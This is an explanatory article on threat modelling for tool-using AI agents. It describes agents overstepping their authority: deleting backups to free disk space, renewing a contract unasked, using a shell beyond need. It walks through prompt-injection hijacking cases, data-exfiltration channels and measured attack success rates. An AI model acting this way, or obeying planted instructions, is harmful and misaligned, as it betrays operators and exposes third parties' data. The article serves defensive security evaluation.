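# Threat modelling for AI agents with tool access in cybersecurity

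## What a threat model for an AI agent contains

A threat model is a written account of who or what could harm a computer system, by which steps, and what has to be true for those steps to work. Software engineers have written threat models for decades. AI agents, which are language models that operate computers with little supervision, have only recently needed them, and the older methods fit these agents imperfectly.

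An administrator at a small company who wants to update an old web server can ask a language model for help in a chat window. The model explains what to do and suggests some commands. She reads them, leaves out the one that looks wrong and types the rest herself. A mistake by the model cannot affect the server until she acts on it.

Suppose a user gives a chat model a terminal, a network connection and the password to her company's cloud account. She writes "get the web server up to date" and leaves it unattended. A program passes the model's commands to the terminal, feeds the output back and prompts it for the next command until the model reports that it has finished. The model has the same abilities it had in the chat window, but it can now take the company offline while she is away.

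The terminal and the loop make the model an agent, which is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools over many steps. A tool is any function outside the model that the model's output can trigger, such as the terminal. The harness is the program that runs the loop and gives the model its prompts, memory and tools. A permission is what a tool or credential lets the agent read, change, run or contact. The cloud password lets the agent do much more than update one server, probably including deleting the backups. Autonomy is how much the agent decides and does before a person must act or approve. Here, the agent works alone for a lunch hour. Permissions and autonomy vary separately. She could give the agent the full password but approve every command, or leave it running all night with a key that only reads files.

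The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition and uses the term for a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. By that definition, the agent is the whole system, including the harness and tools. A threat model has to cover the whole system under any definition, because other parts of it can change while the model stays the same, such as when an administrator leaves the agent unattended.

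### Threat models, capability evaluations and risk estimates

People often treat a test score as if it were a finding about danger. A capability evaluation answers a narrower question: what can the model do? Testers might put the model in front of twenty deliberately vulnerable servers and find that it breaks into fourteen. A threat model for the company's agent would contain something of a different kind. For instance: a stranger plants text on a web page, the agent reads the page while looking up the update, follows the planted text, and uses the cloud password to copy customer records to an outside address. A risk estimate then puts numbers on that story. If it happens with a probability of 2% a year and costs $300,000 when it does, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. (All of these figures are invented.)

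*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and that developers too often present them as the output. It starts from an older definition of risk as three things: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A score of fourteen servers out of twenty is none of these, because it leaves out who would use the ability, against whom, and how the break-in would lead to a loss. In the company's case, if the administrator replaced the cloud password with a key that can only update the one server, the agent would still score fourteen out of twenty, but the scenario involving the customer records would no longer work.

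Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling and estimation as parts of a larger activity, risk modelling. They say that estimates without scenarios give no comprehensive picture, and that scenarios without estimates cannot support a decision about trade-offs. Both claims seem right, but threat models and estimates are still worth documenting separately. A threat model goes wrong by leaving something out, whereas an estimate goes wrong by including a bad number, which is hard to catch with so little historical data on AI.

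Definitions of a threat also differ. Touzet and colleagues reserve threat modelling for cases where an adversary usually intends the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise describes it as anticipating how "threat actors" might use advanced AI to do damage. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) defines a threat more broadly, as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on a system's resources. The broader definition is better for agents because an agent that misreads its task and deletes the backups does the same damage as an attacker who deletes them deliberately.

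### Four inherited tools

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. Each threat-modelling tool below was first developed to describe something other than an AI agent, and its assumptions about the attacker hold less well when the system is an agent.

STRIDE is a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg wrote so that Microsoft's product teams could examine a design for threats before release. It covers six kinds: spoofing (passing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (acting and then being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). A web page that imitates a login screen to collect passwords is an example of spoofing, and a user reading a file that the system should have kept from her is an example of information disclosure. Reviewers diagram how data moves through the product and,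 as Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes, check each element for all six threats.

Some of the six STRIDE categories apply easily to the company's agent. One is repudiation, which Microsoft now explains as a user denying an action when nobody else can prove otherwise. The agent logs in with the administrator's password, so the log records everything it does under her name, and nobody can prove whether she or the agent deleted a file.

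Elevation of privilege is harder to apply, because an attacker who plants text on a web page gains no rights of his own and instead uses the agent's. Kohnfelder and Garg listed a similar threat, in which a server performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user because it fails to act with that user's own limited rights. A programmer can fix that server by adding the missing check, but a language model has no single line where such a check would go, because it takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The Frontier Model Forum traces planted-text attacks to systems that lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

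The 1999 paper also closes with a section on threats that it says software cannot fully address. These include an administrator who turns rogue and, more commonly according to the paper, one who browses the web while logged in with full rights. An agent that reads web pages while holding a cloud password poses much the same threat as the second administrator, so a problem that STRIDE left to company policy becomes central to the agent's threat model.

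Attack trees start from the attacker's goal and work down. In Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, the example is a safe. The root of the tree is "open the safe", and below it stand the alternatives: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Alternatives form an OR node. Where the attacker needs several things at once, they form an AND node: to overhear the combination he must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud. The analyst researches a cost for each of the lowest entries, the leaves, and works upwards by two rules:

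- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its children

Under these rules, raising the cost of the cheapest attack helps only until another attack becomes cheaper. In one version of Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If paying that person more raises the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the attacker switches to threats.

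An agent mostly changes the numbers on the leaves of such a tree. In another invented example, an attack needs three steps that cost $10,000, $5,000 and $45,000, while a separate route to the same goal costs $20,000. If an agent makes the two cheaper steps free, the three-step attack drops from $60,000 to $45,000, but the cost at the root stays at $20,000 because the other route is still cheaper. If the agent makes only the expensive step free, the three-step attack drops to $15,000 and becomes the cheapest route. Making a step cheaper can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the other costs in the tree.

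Schneier insists that an attack tree is useless without knowledge of the attackers, who differ in skill, access, money and appetite for risk. These differences affect which attacks they are likely to try, so a graduate student acting out of boredom, for example, is unlikely to use bribery. An AI agent can now supply skills that an attacker lacks, but not the willingness to take risks.

The cyber kill chain comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven successive phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. For example, an attacker finds names in a conference programme, hides malicious code in a document and emails it. When the recipient opens the document, the code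 runs, installs a back door and contacts the attacker's server. The attacker then looks for files to take.

The paper focuses on "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups that run campaigns against the same targets for years. Its argument is optimistic: the attacker must complete every phase, so a working defence at any phase breaks the chain. Intrusions are also only worthwhile if the attackers reuse tools and infrastructure, which makes repeated attacks easier to detect. In the paper's example campaign, the attackers returned in March with new packaging and a new delivery route but the same exploit as in December, and a defence still stopped them.

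Two of the premises look weaker when agents are involved. Hutchins and colleagues describe malware that waits for manual interaction, with intruders getting their "hands on the keyboard" once the connection is up. An agent can do this manual work, so the number of skilled people no longer limits the number of intrusions in the same way. The premise about reuse is harder to judge. An agent that rewrites its tools for each target would leave defenders less repetition to recognise, though agents built on the same model may well repeat themselves in other ways.

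The chain also gets shorter when the target runs an agent of its own. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender containing hidden instructions. The recipient's email agent reads the message, collects sensitive mail from the inbox and forwards it to the attacker. Because the agent can already read the inbox and send email, the attacker doesn't need to install anything or run a control server, and defences that watch for installation or command and control have nothing to detect.

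MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It began in 2013 as a record of how advanced groups behave inside Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its two main levels as tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for acting, and techniques, which are the methods used. For example, getting login credentials is a tactic, and extracting stored ones from a machine the attacker already controls is a technique for doing so. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, because an attacker's aims change during an operation and some tactics go unused.

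MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is large and keeps changing, so a threat model that cites it ought to say which version it means. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. That release also adds techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Six months earlier, MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 had split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two called Stealth and Defense Impairment. The entries come mainly from public reports of real incidents, which ties the catalogue to what attackers have done but leaves gaps where an agent does something that nobody has yet reported.

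### Three routes to harm

With AI agents, the attacker is not always outside the system trying to get in, and sometimes there is no attacker. The inherited threat modelling tools mostly assume an outside attacker.

In misuse, a person with harmful intent directs the agent. The adversary takes the administrator's role, choosing the harness, writing the goal and supplying the credentials, which may be stolen. The agent does what this operator asks, and the victim is a third party.

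In hijacking, an outsider redirects someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads, as with the web page and the email above. The adversary never logs in, and the operator is one of the victims. The Frontier Model Forum says an attacker can also slowly corrupt the memory an agent keeps between tasks, or compromise a tool, whose output goes straight into the text the model works from. An "outsider" here is anyone without authority over the agent, which can include its user. For example, if a customer types hostile instructions into a shop's support agent, the customer is the adversary and the shop is the operator.

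A scope violation occurs when an agent takes an action its operator did not authorise, even though nobody attacked it. For example, an administrator asks an agent to update a server. The update fails because the disk is full, so the agent deletes the backups to make room, which its cloud password allows. The Frontier Model Forum also recognises this kind of harm, in which an agent tries to fulfil a benign request in a way the user did not intend.

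An attack tree doesn't help much with the deleted backups, because nobody set out to delete them or spent anything to do it. The kill chain doesn't help much either. STRIDE is somewhat more useful because its categories describe effects, and losing backups damages data whoever caused it. Some analysts would rather treat the agent as the adversary, as security teams do with an employee who might turn against the company, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions agents as possible insider threats. This works well for finding bad outcomes because the analyst has to ask what the worst use of the agent's permissions would be, without having to decide whether the agent wants anything.

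The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents covers securing agents deployed for benign purposes, including the risks of hijacking and scope violation. It expressly treats the risk from attackers who use agents as separate. The Forum's report on advanced cyber risks is mostly about those attackers. The division makes sense because a company protecting its own email agent has a different job from a developer worried about criminals.

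An evaluator needs to consider both hijacking and misuse, mainly because the safeguards against one do not protect against the other. Tight permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do when its operator is honest, but they do nothing against misuse, because the criminal operator sets the permissions. Training a model to refuse malicious requests may stop the criminal, but it does not prevent the hijacking of an administrator's agent, because the administrator's request is innocent and gives the model nothing to refuse. A model could therefore look safe in tests of one threat and be dangerous in tests of the other. A single attack can also combine the two, when someone directs his own agent to write the messages that hijack another person's.

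Threat modelling follows a fairly fixed order. The evaluator lists the agent's tools and permissions, rates its autonomy, and identifies the people who direct it, help it, approve its actions or are deceived by it. The evaluator combines these into threat scenarios, each with an actor, a target, a sequence of steps and a harm. The evaluator then looks for the steps where an agent makes a real difference and chooses which scenarios to test. The tests are run inside containment, and the evaluator revises the model when results or incidents contradict it.

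## Listing the agent's tools and what its permissions allow in combination

A threat model for an agent starts with a list of its tools. Suppose the company that left an agent updating its web server now builds an assistant for its sales staff. The assistant can read the shared sales mailbox, browse the web, query the customer database, send email, and run code on a machine with no network connection. Each tool is ordinary, and a manager who reviewed them one at a time would probably approve all five.

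### What to record about each tool

For each tool, the evaluator writes down what it reads, changes, runs and contacts. The evaluator also notes whose credential the tool uses, how long that credential lasts, and whether the tool's output can contain text that a stranger wrote. The company's list might look like this:

| Tool | Reads | Changes or runs | Contacts | Credential | Strangers' text in output? |
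|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | All sales email | Nothing | Mail server | Sales team's login, no expiry | Yes |
| Browse web | Public pages | Nothing | Any website | None | Yes |
| Query customer database | Customer records | Nothing | Database | Service account, no expiry | No |
| Send mail | Nothing | Sends messages | Any address | Sales team's login, no expiry | No |
| Run code offline | Files the agent supplies | Runs programs in a throwaway workspace | Nothing | None | No |

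The "Contacts" column is easy to get wrong for a web browser, which can send data out as well as read pages. The address that the agent requests can contain data, and the site's owner can log it. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless". They include a request to a web service, an image that loads from outside, and a link that the user clicks.

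Some products have leaked data through channels that looked safe. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain externally hosted images, so opening an email could send data to an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Cowork by default limited outgoing traffic to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. The security firm Prompt Armor showed that an attacker with their own Anthropic account could collect stolen files there. An evaluator should therefore record each destination's name and who can receive data there.

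The "No" for the customer database is an assumption that somebody should check. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a public web form that fed sales records at Salesforce, the customer-management software company. When an employee asked an AI agent about the resulting record, the agent read the instructions too. If customers can fill in any field in the company's own database, the entry should be "Yes".

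Credentials are hard to list because an agent often has some that belong to no particular tool. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the keys, network access and system privileges that an agent inherits from the machine it runs on. If the company moved its code tool to a networked server with a cloud key in the settings, any program the agent ran could use that key. Goel also describes an agent that works inside a restricted environment but can start a software-deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs with production credentials, so the agent can indirectly do things that its environment forbids. The entry for such a tool therefore has to include any process the tool can start.

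*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classes the output of every tool as untrusted, along with web pages and user input. "Yes" is therefore a sensible default for the last column, and an evaluator who writes "No" should be able to explain why.

The list also goes out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action in an update. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them, and testing tools both individually and in combination.

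### Harmless permissions that combine

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for a dangerous combination. It consists of three properties:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent that has all three collect private data and send it to him.

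In the sales assistant, the mailbox tool has two of the properties, private data and untrusted content. The browser also has two, untrusted content and outward communication. The database tool has only private data, the send-mail tool has only outward communication, and the offline code tool has none. No tool has all three, so a tool-by-tool review finds nothing wrong. But five tools make ten pairs, and three of those pairs have all three properties:

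- read mailbox and browse web
- read mailbox and send mail
- browse web and query customer database

With the second pair, a stranger can email the sales team instructions for the assistant to find recent contracts and forward them. The assistant reads the email with one tool and carries out the instructions with the other. With the third pair, the instructions come from a web page, and the assistant leaks customer records by including them in the address of the next page it requests.

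Checking pairs is enough here only because of how the properties are distributed among these tools. If three tools each had a different one of the three properties, no pair would have all three, but the full set would. It is safer to combine the properties of all the tools the agent can use in a session, and then use the pairs to decide which tools to remove. In this example, the company can keep at most three tools together. The code tool is safe to keep in any case, and it can be combined with the mailbox and the database, the database and outgoing mail, or the browser and outgoing mail. If the database turns out to contain text from a public form, the database and outgoing mail become a fourth dangerous pair.

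A single product can also have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard way of connecting tools to models. The server could read both public issues, which anyone can file, and private code repositories, and it could create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. Willison argues that MCP makes such combinations likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor can check the combination.

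The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If the company let the code tool work on its real files, an attacker could email the assistant instructions to delete them, and no data would need to leave the company. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in a later post, *New prompt injection papers*, and credits Meta with closing it.

### The Rule of Two and the confused deputy

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) keeps the untrusted-content property and broadens the other two. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

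- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" covers deleting a file or altering a setting. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or through another reliable check.

Under the broader properties, the sales assistant's code tool has B and C if it can overwrite the company's files. Pairing it with either the mailbox or the browser then breaks the rule, because both can supply hostile text. In that case, five of the ten pairs break the rule, compared with three under the trifecta.

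Meta gives examples of agents that lack one of the properties. A travel assistant keeps A and B, and asks the user to confirm any booking. An internal coding agent keeps B and C, and filters what it reads by author. An agent can also switch during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This prevents theft, but the web text stays in the agent's context, and instructions planted there could lead the agent to damage the internal systems unless it also loses the power to change them.

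Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", including A and C. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that do not matter. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the result depend on what the evaluator counts as sensitive. For example, the browser and outgoing mail together pass the rule only if the company's email account is not counted as sensitive. It probably should be, because a hijacked assistant could send fraudulent invoices from it.

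The rule also covers only hijacking. Meta lists agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, and attackers who use agents themselves among the risks it leaves out. The agent that deleted the backups to free disk space would have passed because it had B and C but no hostile input. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing a contract is a legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. To find such cases, the evaluator has to compare the agent's permissions with its task.

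The confused deputy, an older idea in computer security, is a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who has less. In Microsoft's 1999 paper on threats, the server that performed privileged operations for an unauthorised user was a confused deputy. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the threats that appear once an agent can use tools. One of Goel's scenarios fits this description well. An assistant runs on company-wide credentials, so an employee who has no access to a code repository can ask it to fetch the code for her. This requires no text from strangers and no outward channel, so checking for the trifecta would not catch it.

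The usual remedy is to make the program act with the requester's rights. Goel recommends tokens that let the agent do only what the current user could do, and these would stop the employee. They would not protect the sales assistant, because it treats the stranger's request as if it came from the user. The assistant's users are entitled to read the mailbox and send mail, and an attacker needs no other rights.

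### Splitting the tools between two agents

An obvious fix is to divide the tools between two agents so that each passes the trifecta test on its own. The company could give one agent the mailbox, the database and the offline code tool, which expose it to private data and untrusted content but can't send data out. The other could have the browser and outgoing mail, which expose it to untrusted content and can send data out, but give it no access to private data.

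The two agents still have to work together, so the company lets them exchange messages. A stranger then emails the sales team. The first agent reads the email, collects customer records as it instructs, and passes them to the second agent with a request to mail them to an outside address. The request looks routine because the first agent's job is to pass on replies to customers. Exchanging messages has restored the dangerous combination, although neither agent has gained a tool.

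The attack also works in the other direction. The second agent reads a hostile web page and includes the page's instructions in an answer to the first agent. The first agent then collects the records and sends them back in its next question. The message link therefore needs its own entry in the inventory, and the entry's "Contacts" column should include everything the agent at the other end can contact.

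Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a formal method for finding such links in a large organisation. Parisel argues that least privilege, the rule that a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires, is not sufficient for agents because it examines each identity separately. The method arranges all the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, departments below it and individual systems at the ends. The distance between two permissions is

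distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branching point that the two resources share. F is a multiplier that runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive ones. Two ordinary systems in different departments meet only at the root, where D is 0, so their distance is 0.5. Two ordinary systems in the same department have a D of at least 1 and a distance of at most 0.125. Even the maximum multiplier would raise that only to 0.25, so a combination that crosses departments always ranks higher.

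Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another when two conditions hold. The agents must be able to exchange messages, or the first must be able to write something the second reads. The largest distance between the relevant permissions must also reach a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective reach includes the permissions of every agent it can get to by following the arrows. Parisel treats message links as two-way even if they look one-way, because answers, files and tool outputs can carry influence back.

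In the example, the database might belong to the sales department and outgoing mail to the IT department. With a multiplier of 1.75 for the database, the distance is 0.875, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the two agents.

Parisel presents a design method, not an experiment, and is clear that an arrow marks possible exposure and does not prove that data flows. The method misses combinations of permissions on the same resource because the distance between them is zero. If one agent could only read the sales mailbox and another could only send from it, no threshold above zero would connect them, although together they make the simplest case of the trifecta. Parisel leaves such combinations to ordinary access controls. The method does cover gatekeeping, where an agent cannot read the payroll but can approve another agent's access to it. An evaluator looking only for Willison's three properties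 would probably overlook that agent.

### How often hijacking succeeds

The inventory shows what a hijacked agent could do, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed in hijacking one. In recent measurements, the success rate ranges from none of the attempts to all of them.

Goel built a small agent on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and gave it tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. The agent went through four scenarios ten times each without protections and ten times each with them, or 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret or using a privileged tool it did not need. Without protections, the results were:

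- the agent used the shell when the file tools would have been enough in 40% of runs
- it followed instructions planted in a repository's files in 90%
- it exposed secrets from its environment in 100%
- a pipeline script leaked secrets in 100%

With only ten runs per scenario, nine unsafe runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Goel reports that simple protections, such as removing unneeded tools and clearing secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe outcomes. The 40% figure is the lowest of the four but matters most for the inventory, because nobody was attacking the agent in that scenario. The agent had a more powerful tool than it needed and sometimes used it, so an evaluator should record what each tool can do and not just what the designers expect the agent to do with it.

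Attackers who can try repeatedly do much better than attackers with a single prepared text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues, covers 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its own rules). It compares static attacks, which use fixed text, with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. One kind of adaptive attack used a second model that had access to the defended system's outputs over 32 sessions of five rounds each.

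In the results Willison reproduces, five of the 12 defences blocked every static attack, but adaptive automated attacks succeeded against those five at rates between 71% and 99%. More than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12. The team also ran a competition with 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, and the participants defeated every defence. A low success rate for static attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

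The most favourable recent result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison reports that the testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which they had withheld from Anthropic, on the coding agents publicly available on July 17, 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in "auto mode", a setting in which software approves most of the agent's actions.

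The 720 attempts are probably not independent, because attempts at the same scenario are likely to fail for the same reason. Counting the 72 scenarios instead gives an upper limit of about 4% on the success rate for new scenarios of the same kind. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.4%. The result is stronger evidence about persistent attackers if the testers could rewrite a scenario after watching it fail, which is how the 2025 team broke the 12 defences.

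Willison would like independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could stop every attack. He imagines a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests, so the agent would have no suspicious instruction to reject. Also in July 2026, he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the web-fetching tool of Claude's ordinary chat product. The tool was supposed to block addresses that an attacker had made the model construct, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose links let the model spell out private details one letter at a time, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the hole.

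The two main results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Nasr and colleagues tested published defences, while Trajectory Labs tested complete products with newer models. Ordinary prompt injections now probably fail most of the time against the best-protected coding agents. A threat model should still assume that some attempts will succeed if the attacker is well resourced or if a company has assembled the agent from its own mix of tools. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attacker who sends a thousand emails can expect about ten successes.

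### What three controls remove and what they cost

Least privilege eliminates some dangerous combinations by removing tools and permissions. If the sales assistant can't send mail, it can no longer leak the mailbox by email, but it can still do so through the browser. The company would have to restrict the browser too, and the assistant could then neither answer customers nor look anything up. Willison considers the outward channel the easiest of the three properties to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach. It limits outgoing requests, but planted instructions can still affect the answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says the mode has "some tradeoffs on functionality and utility" and is meant for people at elevated risk.

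A finer version of least privilege limits the inputs to a tool. For example, the company could let the assistant send mail only to addresses already in the customer database. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which such rules brought the success rate of attacks close to zero. But people have to write the rules by hand and cannot list every acceptable input. The paper's own system, also called AgentGuardian, records an agent's normal behaviour during a trial period and then permits only the kinds of input and the sequences of tool calls it recorded.

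This saves work, but it can block a legitimate request that nobody made during the trial. It also works only if nobody attacked the agent in that period. Reading an email and then sending one is routine for the sales assistant, so a rule about sequences would not stop the theft, and the rule about addresses would have to.

Least privilege is broader than the other two controls and also limits harm when there is no attacker. For example, a key that can only update one server prevents an agent from deleting the backups, whatever its reason for trying.

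Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. The sales team's login in the inventory never expires, so an attacker who stole it could read the mailbox until somebody noticed. A token that lasts 15 minutes and only allows reading mail would be much less useful to him. But a hijacked agent can forward contracts within seconds, while its token is still valid, so all three dangerous pairs remain. The drawbacks for users are fairly small. Goel mentions extra infrastructure and tokens that are too narrow for some workflows. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent may not cancel a token it has passed to another service, and that cancelling a token does not stop work in progress. Whoever responds to an incident therefore has to stop the agent and cancel the token.

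If separating data from instructions worked, it would remove the danger from untrusted content and let the agent keep its other powers. One approach is to help the model tell the two apart. Spotlighting, for example, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and StruQ trains the model to treat instructions and data differently. In the 2025 tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting and 100% of the time against StruQ.

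Another approach puts the separation in the software around the model. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a trusted sequence of steps apart from untrusted content and tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison singled it out in 2025 as a promising exception after years of "alarmingly little progress". However, Abaev and colleagues point out that most systems of this type need the permitted flow of actions to be defined in advance, which makes it hard for the agent to adapt to anything unforeseen. The sales assistant could still summarise the morning's email. The company probably wanted it to deal with whatever customers ask for, but it could not simply do that, because its steps would then depend on what strangers had written.

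Making an agent less useful can create a new threat. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work may push people towards less governed tools. If the sales staff find the assistant too restricted, one of them may connect a personal agent to the mailbox, and that agent will not be on the company's list.

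## Rating how far the agent acts without a person

An inventory of tools shows what an agent could do to a company, but not how much it could do before anyone looked. That depends on the agent's autonomy. If a salesperson reads every message an email assistant writes before it goes out, an attacker who hijacks the assistant still has to get stolen contracts past that person. If the assistant answers mail unsupervised overnight, the attacker can have the contracts by morning.

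### Five settings behind one word

People call an agent autonomous for at least five reasons:

- steps between approvals: how many actions it takes before a person has to agree to the next one
- choice of subgoals: whether it follows a fixed list or works out for itself what needs doing
- retries: whether it can notice a failed step and try again or try something else
- running time: how long it works before it stops or somebody checks
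- copies: how many instances of it work at once

An agent can rate high on one of these and low on another. A coding agent may plan a whole project alone and still ask before each command. A thousand copies of an agent that each send one email have little freedom individually, but they can finish before a person has read the first message. More copies also take up more of the approver's time. An approver who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour, but 20 copies that each ask six times an hour send 120.

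The most important setting depends on the route to harm. A hijacker benefits from a long gap between approvals because the agent can carry out all of his instructions before it next needs approval. Scope violations often begin with a subgoal the agent sets itself. The web-server agent deleted the backups to free disk space, though nobody had told it to delete them. A criminal running his own agents probably cares most about retries and copies, since he can tolerate many failures if each one uses few resources.

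### A scale for threat models

A simple scale could have five levels, based on approvals and the choice of subgoals:

| Level | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out every action | Gives advice |
| 1 | Approves every action | Proposes actions and performs the approved ones |
| 2 | Sets the goal and approves each new stage | Chooses the steps within a stage |
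| 3 | Sets the goal and sees the result | Chooses the stages and the steps |
| 4 | Sets a standing purpose and may never check | Also decides which tasks to take on and when |

The evaluator writes the other three settings next to the level. The agent that updated a web server over lunch would be rated "level 3, one hour, unlimited retries, one copy". A sales assistant that handles whatever arrives in the mailbox, day and night, is at level 4 even if each job is small, and strangers strongly influence what it works on.

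The rating should follow what the harness enforces. An instruction in the prompt to ask before deleting anything doesn't count as human approval, because the agent can misread it and a hijacker can override it. Approval by software, as in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agents, may be a good control, but it doesn't count either because no person has reviewed the action. Some agents need a separate rating for each tool, for instance if they can browse freely but have to ask before sending mail.

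Zhang and colleagues use a scale with three tiers. An agent with cognitive autonomy can reason, plan and remember. An agent with executional autonomy can also use tools, and collective autonomy arises when several agents work together. The scale is useful for finding new kinds of threat. A false belief is only misinformation in an agent that just reasons, but it leads to a wrong action once the agent has tools, and it can spread through a group. However, the tiers don't show whether a person must approve the agent's actions. The web-server agent has executional autonomy whether the administrator approves every command or leaves the agent to run unattended.

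Zhang and colleagues also mention five autonomy levels from Google DeepMind, which Su and colleagues used to study weaknesses in agents' memory and planning. Zhang and colleagues object that this analysis concentrates on single agents. Levels 0 to 4 have the same gap, and recording the number of copies only partly fills it, because it leaves out whether the copies exchange messages.

### Why recovery from errors matters

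*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. If an agent had a 90% chance of succeeding at each step (an invented figure) and gave up at its first failure, its chance of completing the attack would be 0.9^32, or about 3%.

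Now let it try each failed step once more. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance of finishing is 0.99^32, or about 72%. In general, with a success rate of p per attempt, r retries per step and n steps:

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1))^n

A second retry brings the figure to about 97%. Without retries, a model would need to succeed at 99% of steps to reach 72%, so in this example one retry has the same effect as cutting the error rate tenfold. A harness that lets the agent try again can therefore raise the success rate more than a better model would.

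The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the agent notices every failure, and that failing does no harm. All three are doubtful.

A retry helps if the first attempt failed through bad luck, such as a dropped connection, but not if the agent lacks a skill the step requires. Dependence between different steps, by contrast, raises the chance of finishing. If the 90% came from an agent that can complete every step on nine networks out of ten and none on the tenth, it would finish 90% of the time without retries. Testers can't always tell why an agent failed. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI's tests don't show whether a model failed because it lacked cyber skills or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

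An agent also won't retry a failed step if it thinks the step succeeded. If it notices only half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps falls from 72% to 16%.

The third assumption fails if a defender can detect the attack. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out, the chance of finishing with one retry per step is again 16%. Unlimited retries raise it only to about 18%, because every further failure risks another alarm. With a 20% chance of detection per failure, the figures are 40% for one retry and 49% for unlimited retries. Successful steps can raise alarms too. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, even an attacker who never fails completes all 32 steps only about half the time.

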